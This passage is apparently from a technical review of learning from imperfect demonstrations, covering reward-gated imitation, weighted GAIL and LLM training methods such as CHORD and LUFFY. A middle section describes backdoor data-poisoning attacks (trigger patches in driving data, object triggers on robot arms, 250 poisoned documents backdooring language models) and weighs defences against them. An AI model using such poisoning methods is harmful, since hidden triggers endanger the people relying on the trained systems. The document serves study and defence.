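The experiments tested the method on six simulated control tasks, using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO. Each learner received ten recordings, five of which contained noisy demonstrations from an immature agent, and then practised for 500 iterations. Every experiment was repeated five times. The table gives the average reward over the whole run with PPO.

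| Task | No demonstrations | Unweighted demonstrations | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −338 | −160 | 203 |
| Hopper | 1,709 | 1,411 | 2,025 |
| Humanoid | 437 | 478 | 504 |
| HumanoidStandup | 78,770 | 84,537 | 86,101 |
| InvertedPendulum | 881 | 633 | 865 |
| Walker2d | 1,753 | 1,798 | 2,455 |

With TRPO, adaptive weights also beat the learner without demonstrations on five of the six tasks. They lost to it on InvertedPendulum with both algorithms, although the paper says the method is "always superior" to plain reinforcement learning. That task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the learner without demonstrations already did it well, so there was little room for improvement.

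### Early help and late harm

Ning and Huang also observed that unweighted demonstrations raised performance quickly at first but later limited it. Their explanation is that almost any demonstration is better than a beginner's policy, but the noisy half of the data holds the policy back once it has improved.

The paper reports results for twelve combinations of task and algorithm. The average reward over a run is higher if the learner improves early, while the maximum reward measures the best performance it reached. Compared with no demonstrations, unweighted demonstrations raised the average in nine of the twelve cases but the maximum in only five. On Walker2d with TRPO, they raised the average from 1,153 to 2,001, but the maximum fell slightly, from 2,615 to 2,595. On Hopper with PPO, the maximum fell from 2,640 to 1,954. Adaptive weights raised the maximum in ten of the twelve cases.

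This is the expected effect of a permanent bias. A fixed weight on the demonstrations pulls the policy towards the demonstrators' average behaviour, which helps only while the policy is worse than that average. Someone who compares learners after a short test run may therefore conclude that bad demonstrations are useful.

Using the demonstrations only at the start did not solve the problem. One comparison method cloned all the demonstrations and then learned from rewards alone, and its average was lower than that of learning without demonstrations in eight of the twelve cases. The bad demonstrations may not be the only reason. Nair and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy also failed in their stacking task, because the first round of updates, which relied on an untrained critic, destroyed what the actor had learned.

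Another comparison method, POfD (Policy Optimization from Demonstrations), gives the learner extra reward for behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. It did worse than learning without demonstrations in nine of the twelve cases. In *Anomaly Guided Policy Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2022), a quarter of the demonstrations came from a good agent and the rest from three poorer ones. In most of the tasks, POfD also did worse than PPO without demonstrations.

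### One good demonstration among a hundred

In self-imitation learning, a learner stores its own past attempts and copies the steps that turned out better than it expected. Pshikhachev, Egorov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations*, put the demonstrations into the same store. Each step has a weight of max(R − V(s), 0), where R is its recorded return and V(s) is the return the learner expects from that state. If a cup on the shelf is worth 1 and V is 0.2, a step from a successful recording has a weight of 0.8. When V reaches 0.9, the weight falls to 0.1. A step from a recording in which the cup falls always has a weight of 0.

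This resembles Ning and Huang's rule, but the demonstrations now compete with the learner's own experience. The learner draws steps with a large positive difference more often, so it soon stops drawing useless demonstrations. The same positive differences train the critic, raising V towards the best returns in the store.

The main test, Chain, is a 40-by-40 version of Deep Sea, the grid task from the study by Hao and colleagues. Moves to the right carry a small penalty, and only an unbroken series of them brings the large reward. A perfect run scores 100. A learner that moves at random would go right at every step in fewer than one in 500 billion episodes. Most of the learners had a million steps of practice, or about 25,000 episodes.

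The experimenters mixed one perfect demonstration with up to 99 adversarial ones that always go left. They tuned all the methods on the mixture with one demonstration of each kind and used the same settings for the other mixtures. Self-imitation from demonstrations performed well in all six mixtures, including the one with 99% bad data. TRPOfD, which restricts how far the policy may move from the demonstrator's and relaxes this limit over time, solved the task only occasionally with the two hardest mixtures. DQfD, which trains the value of each demonstrated action to exceed the values of all other actions, also got worse as the share of bad data grew.

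Without rewards in the recordings, the 99 demonstrations would outweigh the single good one. Pshikhachev and colleagues therefore also tested a version for demonstrations that show only actions. It clones all of them, runs the clone in the environment for 1,000 episodes and stores the results with the rewards. In the hardest mixture, an accurate clone should start to the right in about one of every 100 episodes. It should then continue to the corner, because only the good demonstration covers that part of the grid. About ten of the 1,000 episodes should therefore succeed, and the learner did solve this mixture. Trying out the demonstrated behaviour can thus replace the missing rewards, provided that failed attempts have no serious consequences.

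The same paper includes four robot-control tasks in which all 25 demonstrations were mediocre. The experimenters changed these tasks so that the learner received no reward below a certain speed or, when balancing a pole, above a certain speed.

| Task | Demonstrator | Self-imitation without demonstrations | Self-imitation with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 10.7 | 0.0 | 392.6 |
| Walker | 288.0 | 70.8 | 502.3 |
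| Hopper | 0.4 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| Cartpole | 63.1 | 0.0 | 674.5 |

At first, nearly all the steps the learner drew from the store were demonstrations. Their share fell to zero soon after the learner overtook the demonstrator. The timing differed from run to run, so it would be hard to match with a fixed schedule. The learner without demonstrations used settings tuned for the learner with them, but this probably matters little because the learner without them hardly ever found a reward.

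The method ignores a demonstration that contains useful behaviour but earns no reward. In an example from the paper, a robot has to stack three cubes and a recording shows it stacking two. The recording would help a beginner, but its return is zero.

### Learning values instead of imitating

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* uses a method called Normalized Actor-Critic, which treats the demonstrations as experience and learns the value of each action from the recorded rewards, without an imitation loss. Its policy is a softmax over the estimated values, so there is no separate actor.

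Ordinary value learning works badly on demonstrations alone. If a recording shows a good action earning a high reward, the learner raises its estimate for that action. But it never sees the alternatives, and because the same network estimates their values, those estimates may rise too. The learner then cannot tell whether the action was good or the situation was good regardless of the action.

Normalized Actor-Critic adds a term that lowers the estimates for the alternatives whenever the estimate for the demonstrated action rises. If two actions are equally probable and the demonstrated one turns out 1 point better than expected, this part of the update changes the two estimates in the ratio +0.5 to −0.5. If the outcome is worse than expected, the signs reverse and the learner moves away from the demonstrated action. The learner follows the demonstrations when the rewards give no evidence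 against them.

The paper says Normalized Actor-Critic can learn robustly from data that are corrupted or "even partially adversarial". The experimenters tested this in the car-racing game Torcs, using demonstrations recorded from a trained agent. For 30%, 50% or 80% of the data, they made the agent take the action with the lowest estimated value as it drove, so each mistake also affected what happened next. The agent acts five times per second, so at 30% it took about three of these actions every two seconds. Normalized Actor-Critic did better than cloning and DQfD at 30%, and the paper reports similar results at 50% and 80%.

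These results support a narrower claim than the wording suggests. The corrupted actions were as bad as possible, but the recorded rewards were accurate, and a crash appeared in the data as a penalty of 10 points. An adversary who could also change the rewards would remove the information that protects the learner. The comparisons at each level of corruption were also with imitation methods, so they show that learning values from such data works better than copying the actions, but not that data with 80% bad actions are better than no data.

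In another experiment, every demonstration took the longer of two routes through a small grid. Both Normalized Actor-Critic and DQfD first learned the longer route. During practice, Normalized Actor-Critic found the shorter one, while DQfD kept taking the longer one. The paper attributes this difference to DQfD's imitation loss. But DQfD also kept training on the demonstrations during practice, while Normalized Actor-Critic did not.

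Here too, the demonstrations helped at first and hurt later. When trained on recordings of three non-expert humans playing Torcs, DQfD initially did better than Normalized Actor-Critic but was soon overtaken.

### When the value estimates come from the bad demonstrations

All these gates depend on a value estimate, and the same demonstrations that the gate is supposed to check may have shaped that estimate.

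Suppose every recording shows the handle grasp, which succeeds 40% of the time. Nair and colleagues' critic also trains on the demonstrations, so its value estimate for that grasp soon reaches about 0.4. It has no data on the body grasp, so its estimate there is arbitrary. If that estimate is below 0.4, the filter keeps the demonstrations and the policy converges on the handle grasp.

Random exploration can correct this in simple tasks. The learner in that study takes a random action 10% of the time. If the grasp were a single choice between two options, the learner would try the body in about 5% of its attempts and soon discover that this grasp succeeds 90% of the time. But if the body grasp took ten consecutive movements that the recordings never show, random actions would produce it only once in ten billion attempts, even if every random movement happened to be the right one. The filter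 is therefore least reliable in long tasks with rare rewards, where learners need demonstrations most.

A second problem is that the critic estimates an action's value by assuming the current policy will act afterwards. If the policy has learned to open the gripper too early, even a perfect grasp ends with a dropped cup. The critic then gives that grasp a low value, and the filter may reject a good demonstration of it.

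Gates that use recorded returns have a different weakness, because they count successes but not failures. Suppose the learner succeeds half the time, so V is 0.5, and all the demonstrations show the handle, with 40% of them succeeding. The successful recordings get a weight of 0.5 and the others get zero. The average weight is 0.2, so the learner is still drawn towards the handle, although it already does better without it. When V reaches 0.9, the average weight is still 0.04. Pshikhachev and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that random outcomes can make the critic estimate the highest return instead of the average one. Neither problem can appear in Chain, because the same moves always bring the same reward there.

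They also warn that the estimates may rise without limit in situations that appear in the demonstrations but that the learner never reaches. Imitation updates can only raise V, and the learner gets no practice in those situations that would lower it again. When V is too high, the learner ignores even good demonstrations.

ARRoW-CB avoids these errors by scoring its candidate weights only on rewards from the learner's own practice. A designer could likewise keep the demonstrations out of the critic's training, but if rewards are rare, the critic would then have almost nothing to learn from until the learner first succeeds.

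### Weights computed without rewards

A learner that receives no rewards needs some other sign of quality. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, take it from a discriminator. Their method builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the discriminator is a classifier that tries to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrators'. The learner gets a high artificial reward when the classifier takes its behaviour for a demonstration. In the weighted version, each demonstrated pair of situation and action counts in the classifier's training according to

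w(s, a) = [(1/D − 1) × π(a|s)]^(1/(β+1))

where D is the classifier's probability that the pair came from the learner, π(a|s) is the probability that the learner would take the action, and β here is a setting of the method and not the demonstrator's deliberateness.

Wang and colleagues want this weight to grow with an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the demonstrators' average behaviour. They have no rewards to measure this, so they assume that the advantage equals the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrators take the action. Under that assumption, and with an ideal classifier, the formula reduces to that probability raised to the power 1/β, so the weight measures how common the action is among demonstrations in the same situation.

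With β = 1, the method turns a 70% share of good actions into 84% and a 30% share into 16%. Repeated cloning amplifies the majority in the same way, which is why it needs most actions to be good. With either method, though, a minority of good actions can still be amplified if the mistakes all differ from each other. Wang and colleagues expect this to be typical, because good demonstrations tend to follow regular patterns.

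Their experiments support this for demonstrations from a partly trained agent. They saved an agent at three stages of its training and used equal numbers of demonstrations from each stage. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the average weights were 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587, from the least to the most skilled stage. When half the demonstrations came from the best stage and half from the worst, the robot travelled 182 units if the demonstrations were weighted and 114 if they were not. The agent that provided the best demonstrations travelled 178.

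Wang and colleagues then varied the share of optimal demonstrations for Ant. The weights helped most at 25% and 50%. When the share was 12.5% or zero, learning failed with or without the weights.

Chain is a harder test of the underlying assumption because the demonstrators who always go left are just as consistent as the one who always goes right. In Pshikhachev and colleagues' comparison, weighted GAIL failed to match even the demonstrator's performance. They suggest that the demonstrators' equal consistency may be the reason, although ordinary GAIL also failed and may just be unstable with such mixed data. Adding the real rewards did not make weighted GAIL better than POfD.

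VILD, which Tangkaratt and colleagues proposed in 2019, models the quality of each demonstrator. As Wang and colleagues describe it, VILD assumes that every demonstrator follows the optimal policy plus Gaussian noise, and that the amount of noise varies between demonstrators. This assumption fits an operator with shaky hands well, but the operator who lifts every cup by the handle moves very steadily, so such a model would probably rank him among the best. The entropy-based estimate of deliberateness has the same fault.

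Chen and colleagues use novelty as a sign of quality. Their recordings contain no rewards, although the learner receives some during practice. One anomaly detector measures how unusual an action is compared with the demonstrations, and another measures how unusual the resulting situation is compared with the learner's own past. The learner's bonus is

bonus = (novelty for the learner) × (1 − novelty compared with the demonstrations)

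It is highest for behaviour that resembles the demonstrations and leads somewhere new. On mixed data in which a quarter of the demonstrations were good, the learner came close to the good demonstrator on four tasks, exceeded it on two others, and beat PPO without demonstrations in most cases.

Novelty probably indicated quality here because a beginner rarely reaches the situations a skilled agent does. The paper also gives the example of a maze whose entrance and target are in opposite corners, so a route that gets far from the entrance is both unusual and good. A demonstrator who drives off a bridge also reaches unusual situations. The bonus for copying him should fade, and the real rewards should also discourage the mistake, but only after the learner has made it repeatedly.

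### Tests without a single good demonstration

Most of these studies mixed good and bad demonstrations. The table shows the highest share of poor data in each experiment and what the poor demonstrations were like.

| Experiment | Highest share of poor data | Type of poor data | Result at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and Huang, three control tasks | 100% | Recordings of an immature agent | Better than the methods in the comparison |
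| Pshikhachev and colleagues, control tasks | 100% | Successful but mediocre behaviour | Far better than without demonstrations |
| Pshikhachev and colleagues, Chain | 99% | Always the wrong direction | Solved |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, grid | 100% | A detour that reaches the goal | Found the shorter route |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Torcs | 80% | Actions with the lowest estimated value | Better than cloning and DQfD |
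| Wang and colleagues, Ant | 100% | An earlier stage of training | Broke down |
| Chen and colleagues | About 75% | Agents with less or different training | Mostly better than without demonstrations |

In the experiments with 100% poor data, the demonstrators were still doing part of the task. An immature agent usually moves more sensibly than a random one, and a detour still leads to the goal. Ning and Huang raised the share of noisy demonstrations from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and found that the advantage of their method grew. But they reported improvements relative to other methods instead of actual rewards, so the advantage could have grown only because the other methods got worse.

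In the cleanest test with only wrong demonstrations, every label ARRoW-CB received was shifted, but decisions in that setting do not affect later ones. No study in the table gave a gated learner only harmful demonstrations in a multi-step task and compared it with the same learner without demonstrations.

Chain with only the demonstrators who go left would be such a test, but not a very informative one. Going left all the way has a return of zero. An untrained learner that moves at random is penalized for every move to the right and almost never reaches the corner, so its V is negative and the gate would let the bad demonstrations through. The learner would soon go left every time and score zero, but according to Pshikhachev and colleagues, standard learners without demonstrations end up doing the same, so the demonstrations would do little harm. A better test would use a task that the learner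 can solve by itself, where bad demonstrations could lower its score.

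## Experiments with demonstrations altered on purpose

In most of those simulations, poor demonstrations led to low rewards, which a learner could notice. An attacker can avoid this by altering only the recordings with red cups. The arm then works well except when someone hands it a red cup, so a test with white cups doesn't reveal the fault. Researchers call such a hidden fault a backdoor, and the feature that activates it a trigger.

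### A car that drives well until a patch appears

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained policies for Car Racing, a simulated driving task. Each policy receives a small colour image and picks one of five actions, such as accelerating or braking. A trained reinforcement-learning agent supplied the demonstrations. The researchers added a tiny patch to some of the images in which the agent accelerated. They did not change the actions, so every altered recording still showed competent driving.

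They altered 5% of the acceleration images, which was 2.31% of the whole data set. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Patch in the training data | Reward in normal driving | How often the policy accelerates when it sees the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 31% |
| Red | 839 | 96% |
| Random noise | 837 | 80% |

The differences in normal driving are about as large as chance would produce, so all three policies would pass an ordinary evaluation. Testing on held-out recordings from the same source would not reveal the attack either, because the patch appears with acceleration there too. The reward gates from the earlier simulations would probably also miss it. The altered steps come from successful driving, so their returns are high, and a learner that practises on a normal track never sees the patch.

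Even a test that happened to include the patch might not raise suspicion. When the researchers showed the red patch at 100 random moments in a run, the average reward fell only from 833 to 795, because accelerating is often harmless. When they showed it at moments that called for a different action, the average fell to about −4,700.

Normal driving suffered only when more than 70–80% of the acceleration images contained the patch, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that training became unstable. A simpler explanation is that the training data had no examples of acceleration without the patch, so the policy didn't accelerate on a normal track. In either case, ordinary tests would catch only an attacker who altered far more data than the attack required.

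### Robot arms that drop a screw

The driving study used one simulated task and inserted the patch digitally. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used two real industrial arms, with ordinary workshop objects as triggers. The arms sorted screws by colour or placed items on a tray. The researchers altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the data, so that the arm dropped an item while lifting it if the trigger was in view.

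Without the trigger, the arms completed 37 of 40 runs. With it, they dropped the item as planned in 36 of 40. The attack's success is much clearer than its effect on normal performance. The paper says that normal performance did not suffer, but it gives no results for a policy trained on unaltered data, and a moderate loss would be hard to detect with ten runs per arm and task.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also argue that conventional safety filters would not stop such a failure. These filters check quantities such as joint positions, speeds and forces, and an arm can drop a screw without exceeding any limit. This is plausible, but they report no test with such a filter.

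Other recent attacks target vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists DropVLA and GoBA from 2025 and SilentDrift from 2026. All three poison the training data and use a visual trigger, and the only test environment the survey lists for them is a simulated benchmark.

### Number or share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few altered demonstrations become harmless to a language model if the data set is large enough. A language model's basic training is a form of behaviour cloning in which every next token is an action.

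The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The altered documents were designed to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. In every configuration, 250 such documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

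Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden a diluting effect of the clean text. But the results were similar when the researchers changed only the amount of data, training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of altered examples needed. According to a formula the researchers fitted to these results, the larger data set requires only three or four more altered examples, though they warn that the formula's exact form is uncertain.

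The likely reason is that the additional data did not contradict the altered examples. If a phrase appears in none of a million ordinary documents, those documents contain no evidence about what should follow it. In the Llama experiment, the researchers always included as many correct refusals as altered examples, and the rest of the data was harmless requests.

### Lowering w for all demonstrations

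If the learner also practises, the effect of a lower w depends on whether its practice includes the trigger. Suppose red cups appear in 1% of the demonstrations, and an attacker has altered all of these to show the handle grasp. Let f be the share of red cups in the robot's practice and p the probability that its policy lifts a red cup by the handle. With averaged losses and the same success rates as before, the part of the objective that concerns red cups is

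(1 − w) × f × (0.5p − 0.9) − w × 0.01 × log p

This is smallest at p = 0.02w / ((1 − w)f), capped at 1. If red cups are as common in practice as in the demonstrations, the robot uses the handle for 22% of them at w = 0.1, as in the earlier calculation for all cups. If they are ten times rarer in practice, it uses the handle for all of them at w = 0.1 and for 20% at w = 0.01. Adding clean demonstrations also helps in these cases, because it reduces the 1%.

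If the robot never practises with a red cup, the altered demonstrations are its only evidence about red cups. In that case f is zero, and the best p is 1 for every w above zero. Lowering w or adding clean demonstrations of white cups does not change which policy minimises the objective.

A lower w could still slow the learner's progress towards that policy. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of altered examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90. If w works similarly, an attacker would need four or five times as many examples after a sixteenfold reduction, but every good demonstration would also have less effect. The comparison is rough because a lower w slows only imitation, not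 all learning as a lower learning rate does.

A growing data set can easily cancel this protection. If an attacker writes a constant share of the contributions, a data set a hundred times as large contains a hundred times as many altered examples. Even a designer who lowers w while the data set grows might therefore end up with a more vulnerable learner.

### Down-weighting demonstrations that conflict with the rest

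A more selective defence would reduce the weight of only the altered demonstrations. In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues attempt this without labels, rewards or practice. Their method, robust maximum-entropy behaviour cloning, gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to the number of demonstrations the designer is willing to trust.

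The method solves two nested problems:

- For any given set of weights, it finds the policy with the highest entropy whose average features match those of the weighted demonstrations. Features are numbers that describe a situation and an action. High entropy here means that the policy commits itself no further than the demonstrations require.
- It chooses the weights that make this highest entropy as low as possible.

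When demonstrations contradict each other, the policy spreads its probability over several actions, which raises the entropy. The method therefore tends to select M demonstrations that agree.

Suppose four recordings show the body grasp and two show the handle. With M = 4, the method can keep the four body recordings, which all agree and so have zero entropy. Three body recordings and one handle recording would have an entropy of 0.56. With M = 5, the method has to put some weight on the handle. With M = 2, a pair of body recordings and a pair of handle recordings both have zero entropy, so entropy does not distinguish the right pair from the wrong one. The method takes the number of bad demonstrations as known, so the designer needs a good estimate of it.

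An earlier version of the work, *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, 2021), tested the weights on a five-by-five grid. Given two correct demonstrations and one adversarial one, the method weighted the correct ones equally and gave the adversarial one zero weight. It also rejected three random demonstrations that outnumbered two correct ones, because the random ones were inconsistent with each other.

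The researchers then tested the method on two standard control tasks: Mountain-Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself up. They made adversarial demonstrations by replacing the good policy's actions with wrong ones, such as the opposite action in Mountain-Car. When two of the six demonstrations were adversarial, the method gave those two a weight of zero and its performance held up, while plain cloning and three methods related to inverse reinforcement learning got worse. With only correct demonstrations, those three methods did better than the tested method, but they also used 1.5 million steps of simulated practice.

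In the third test, three people each made tea 12 times, doing the steps in any order they liked. The researchers added demonstrations that left out an ingredient, and measured how often each method inferred a correct next action. Both plain cloning and the robust method scored 100% on the correct demonstrations. As the share of bad demonstrations grew, cloning got worse, while the robust method held steady until the bad demonstrations outnumbered the good ones. People then guided the arms of a two-armed robot called YuMi through each basic action, and the robot made tea by following the learned sequence.

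*Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning* extends this approach to videos of people making tea and preparing salads, looking for videos whose steps follow a disruptive order. In both settings, the method looks for demonstrations that are visibly wrong as a whole. An error such as leaving out the tea bag is more like an ordinary mistake than a concealed attack.

### Attackers that the entropy rule would miss

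An attacker who supplies most of the data defeats the method. If 20 of 36 recordings leave out the tea bag in exactly the same way, the method can fill its quota of M = 16 entirely with bad recordings.

An attacker whose recordings are consistent may not need a majority, because variety among good demonstrators can help the attacker. Suppose ten honest people make tea, and at one step five add milk first and five add sugar first. Eight altered recordings skip both and stir immediately. With M = 10, the correct number, keeping all the honest recordings gives an entropy of 0.69 at this step. Keeping the eight altered recordings and two honest ones that add milk first gives only 0.50, so the method selects the set with the altered recordings. This example looks at a single step, and better features might show that both honest orders belong to the same task.

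An attacker who imitates good demonstrations almost everywhere is also hard to detect. Suppose 36 recordings have a hundred steps each, and four of them are wrong at one step where the other 32 are right. This disagreement adds about 0.0035 to the average entropy per step. Honest operators add twice as much if they split evenly between two good ways of doing one step.

If the trigger appears only in the altered recordings, no clean recording shows a different action for the same input. In the driving data, the patch always appears with acceleration, which makes the action easier to predict. Kalra and colleagues found that policies trained with somewhat larger patches sometimes drove slightly better, and they suggest that the patch reduced uncertainty about when to accelerate. A rule that favours low entropy might therefore give the altered recordings more weight than the clean ones, if its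 features include the patch. Neither group tested this combination.

### Provenance records and independent demonstrators

A provenance record lists who made each demonstration, when, and what happened to the file afterwards. Once somebody finds one altered recording, the designer can use the record to remove or inspect everything from the same source, though the record alone can't show that a recording is bad. A digital fingerprint taken at the time of recording would reveal later changes to the file, but not whether the demonstrator performed the task wrongly on purpose.

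Provenance records also let a designer limit how much each source contributes. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest setting this limit as a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the data. With at most ten documents per source, an attacker would need 25 sources to place 250 documents. The same limit would not have protected the robot arms, because a single source could have supplied the five demonstrations that were enough there. None of these studies tested provenance records, so their benefit is only inferred.

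Several independent demonstrators give more evidence than repeated choices by one person. In the earlier example with a knowledgeability of 2, a single demonstrator could not move the odds beyond 5.3 to 1. If two more demonstrators had formed their beliefs independently and made the same choice, the odds would rise to about 149 to 1. But if all three learned the task from the same instructor, or one attacker controls all their accounts, the additional recordings add little information.

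Independent demonstrators can expose a backdoor only if their recordings include the trigger. Honest drivers would never record the coloured patch, but the triggers for the robot arms were common workshop objects, so other operators might well have had the same object in view while they moved the screw correctly. Their recordings would then contradict the altered ones. A designer could make this more likely by asking operators to vary the background. The tea-making study doesn't test this defence, because the researchers added the bad demonstrations themselves and none of the three participants acted as an attacker.

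### A small trusted set

A designer may be able to check a few demonstrations carefully and train the learner on them again at the end. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tried this on the screw-sorting task with additional clean data, in amounts labeled 2%, 4% and 8%. With the trigger present, the arm still dropped the screw in four of five runs at 2% and 4%, and in three of five at 8%. It never completed the task. If the percentages refer to the original 50 demonstrations, the largest clean set had only four recordings.

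Results with language models were more encouraging. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmless examples after it had learned a backdoor, and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero within about 100,000 examples. Clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly when the model was still in its initial training.

Much smaller sets worked when they targeted the bad behaviour. In one experiment, a trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer English questions in German. The researchers then trained it on German questions with English answers. About a hundred of these examples, which did not need to contain the trigger, brought the attack's success rate below 30%. But the researchers knew German answers were the problem. The equivalent for a robot arm is less clear, since every normal recording already shows the arm holding on to the screw.

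Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had more success with a defence that uses trusted recordings to identify which parts of the image matter for the task. It looks for suspicious areas elsewhere in the image and removes them before the image reaches the policy. The arm then completed the task in all five runs with the trigger present. The paper also reports one successful attack in five runs, so the two counts either come from separate runs or include a run in which the arm recovered. With the defence running on a small onboard computer, the arm completed 29 cycles in ten minutes, compared with 32 without it.

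This defence relies on the trigger being in the background. An attacker could put the trigger on the screw, where the software leaves the image unchanged, although the gripper might then hide it for part of the movement.

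## Experiments with language models trained on expert solutions

Demonstrations for language models can also be bad even when nobody has tampered with them. Developers often train a model on solutions from a stronger one, and some of those solutions are wrong or too unlike the learner's own writing. In mathematics and programming, the learner can also practise by writing several attempts at a problem. A program rewards each attempt with 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

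A common training rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Expert solutions are supposed to help most in this case.

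### An imitation loss beside the reward

CHORD, the method of Zhang, Xie and colleagues, minimises a weighted sum of a GRPO loss and an imitation loss, where w is the weight on the imitation loss. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate 5,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and used GRPO to train it on 20,000 other mathematics problems. The CHORD-μ version lowers w from 0.9 to 0.05 early in training. The CHORD-φ version keeps w at 0.1 and adds the token weights p(1 − p) described earlier, where p is the model's probability for the token. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of competition problems and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general reasoning.

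| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 |
| Rewards only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 |
| Imitation, then rewards | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 |

A fixed w without token weights worked poorly even with this strong expert. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 lowered performance, and 0.02 gave no significant improvement over training with rewards alone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest that a fixed w made the model keep accommodating two different ways of reasoning.

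The token weights greatly reduce the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Plain imitation raises the score (logit) of a demonstrated token with a gradient of 1 − p, which is 0.99 at p = 0.01. With the factor p(1 − p), the gradient is only about 0.01. Very unlikely steps therefore have little effect, whether they are wrong or correct. A wrong step still has considerable influence where the model is unsure.

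In the example with the two cup grasps, these weights can even remove permanent bias. Suppose again that all demonstrations show the handle and p is the probability of using it. If the factor p(1 − p) only scales the gradient, the combined gradient on the handle's score is

p(1 − p) × [w(1 − p) − 0.5(1 − w)]

For any w up to 1/3, the term in square brackets is never positive, so practice eventually eliminates the handle. Without token weights, the robot kept using it in 22% of attempts even at w = 0.1. At w = 0.5, the token-weighted version still settles at 50%. The protection also fails for any kind of cup that never appears in practice, because the reward term vanishes and the gradient always favours the handle.

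Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried setting w from the learner's own rewards, using w = max(0, threshold − average reward). In a test where the model had to call software tools, accuracy was 78.1% with a threshold of 0.5 and 75.6% with a threshold of 0.7, compared with 77.1% for training on rewards alone.

This rule assumes that low reward means the learner needs more imitation. If the demonstrations cause the low reward, the rule can make things worse. With a threshold of 0.8 and plain imitation, a robot that always uses the handle earns 0.4 on average, so w is 0.4 and the robot keeps using the handle. A robot that starts with the body grasp earns 0.9, so w is zero and the robot never switches. The same rule and demonstrations lead to opposite results, depending on which grasp the robot starts with.

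### An expert solution inside the group

LUFFY, from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), places an expert solution among the model's own attempts and computes the advantages over the whole group, with no separate imitation loss. In a group of seven attempts and one expert solution, the expert solution's influence depends on its advantage as well as its one-in-eight share. If the expert is right, its solution has an advantage of 2.65 when all seven attempts fail, but only 0.38 when six of them succeed. The demonstration's weight therefore falls as the learner improves, without a schedule.

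LUFFY also weights tokens, replacing the usual ratio between two models' probabilities with p / (p + 0.1), where p is the probability that the model being trained gives the token. This multiplies the token's gradient by 0.1p / (p + 0.1)², which is largest at p = 0.1, whereas CHORD's factor is largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, LUFFY's factor is 0.083 and CHORD's is 0.0099, so LUFFY learns much more from low-probability tokens. That helps if the tokens come from good steps, but it can disrupt a model with an established way of working.

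LUFFY had 5,000 expert solutions to CHORD's 500, but in the tool-use test it reached only 76.1%, one point below training on rewards alone. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that LUFFY and training on rewards alone both averaged 42.8% on nine benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method, so they are weak evidence against LUFFY.

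CHORD's imitation loss does not include the reward, so minimizing it makes the tokens of a wrong expert solution more likely. In LUFFY, by contrast, a wrong expert solution has a reward of zero, and its advantage is negative whenever another solution in the group is right.

### The claim that misleading guidance filters itself out

Jiang and colleagues claim that their method, MENTOR, automatically removes misleading expert guidance. MENTOR gives the expert influence while the model is still writing an attempt. At each token, it samples from

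(1 − w) × model's probabilities + w × expert's probabilities

where w grows with the model's uncertainty and reaches 1 for roughly the most uncertain 5% of tokens. The learner then trains on its unguided attempts and on these guided ones.

The proof has the following steps:

1. The objective is the sum of a GRPO term for unguided attempts and a separate term for guided ones.
2. The advantage of a guided attempt is α × max(reward − m, 0) / R, where m is the average reward of the unguided attempts, R is the range of possible rewards and α is a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training.
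3. If rewards are 0 or 1, a wrong guided attempt has a reward of 0. Since m cannot be negative, the maximum is also 0.
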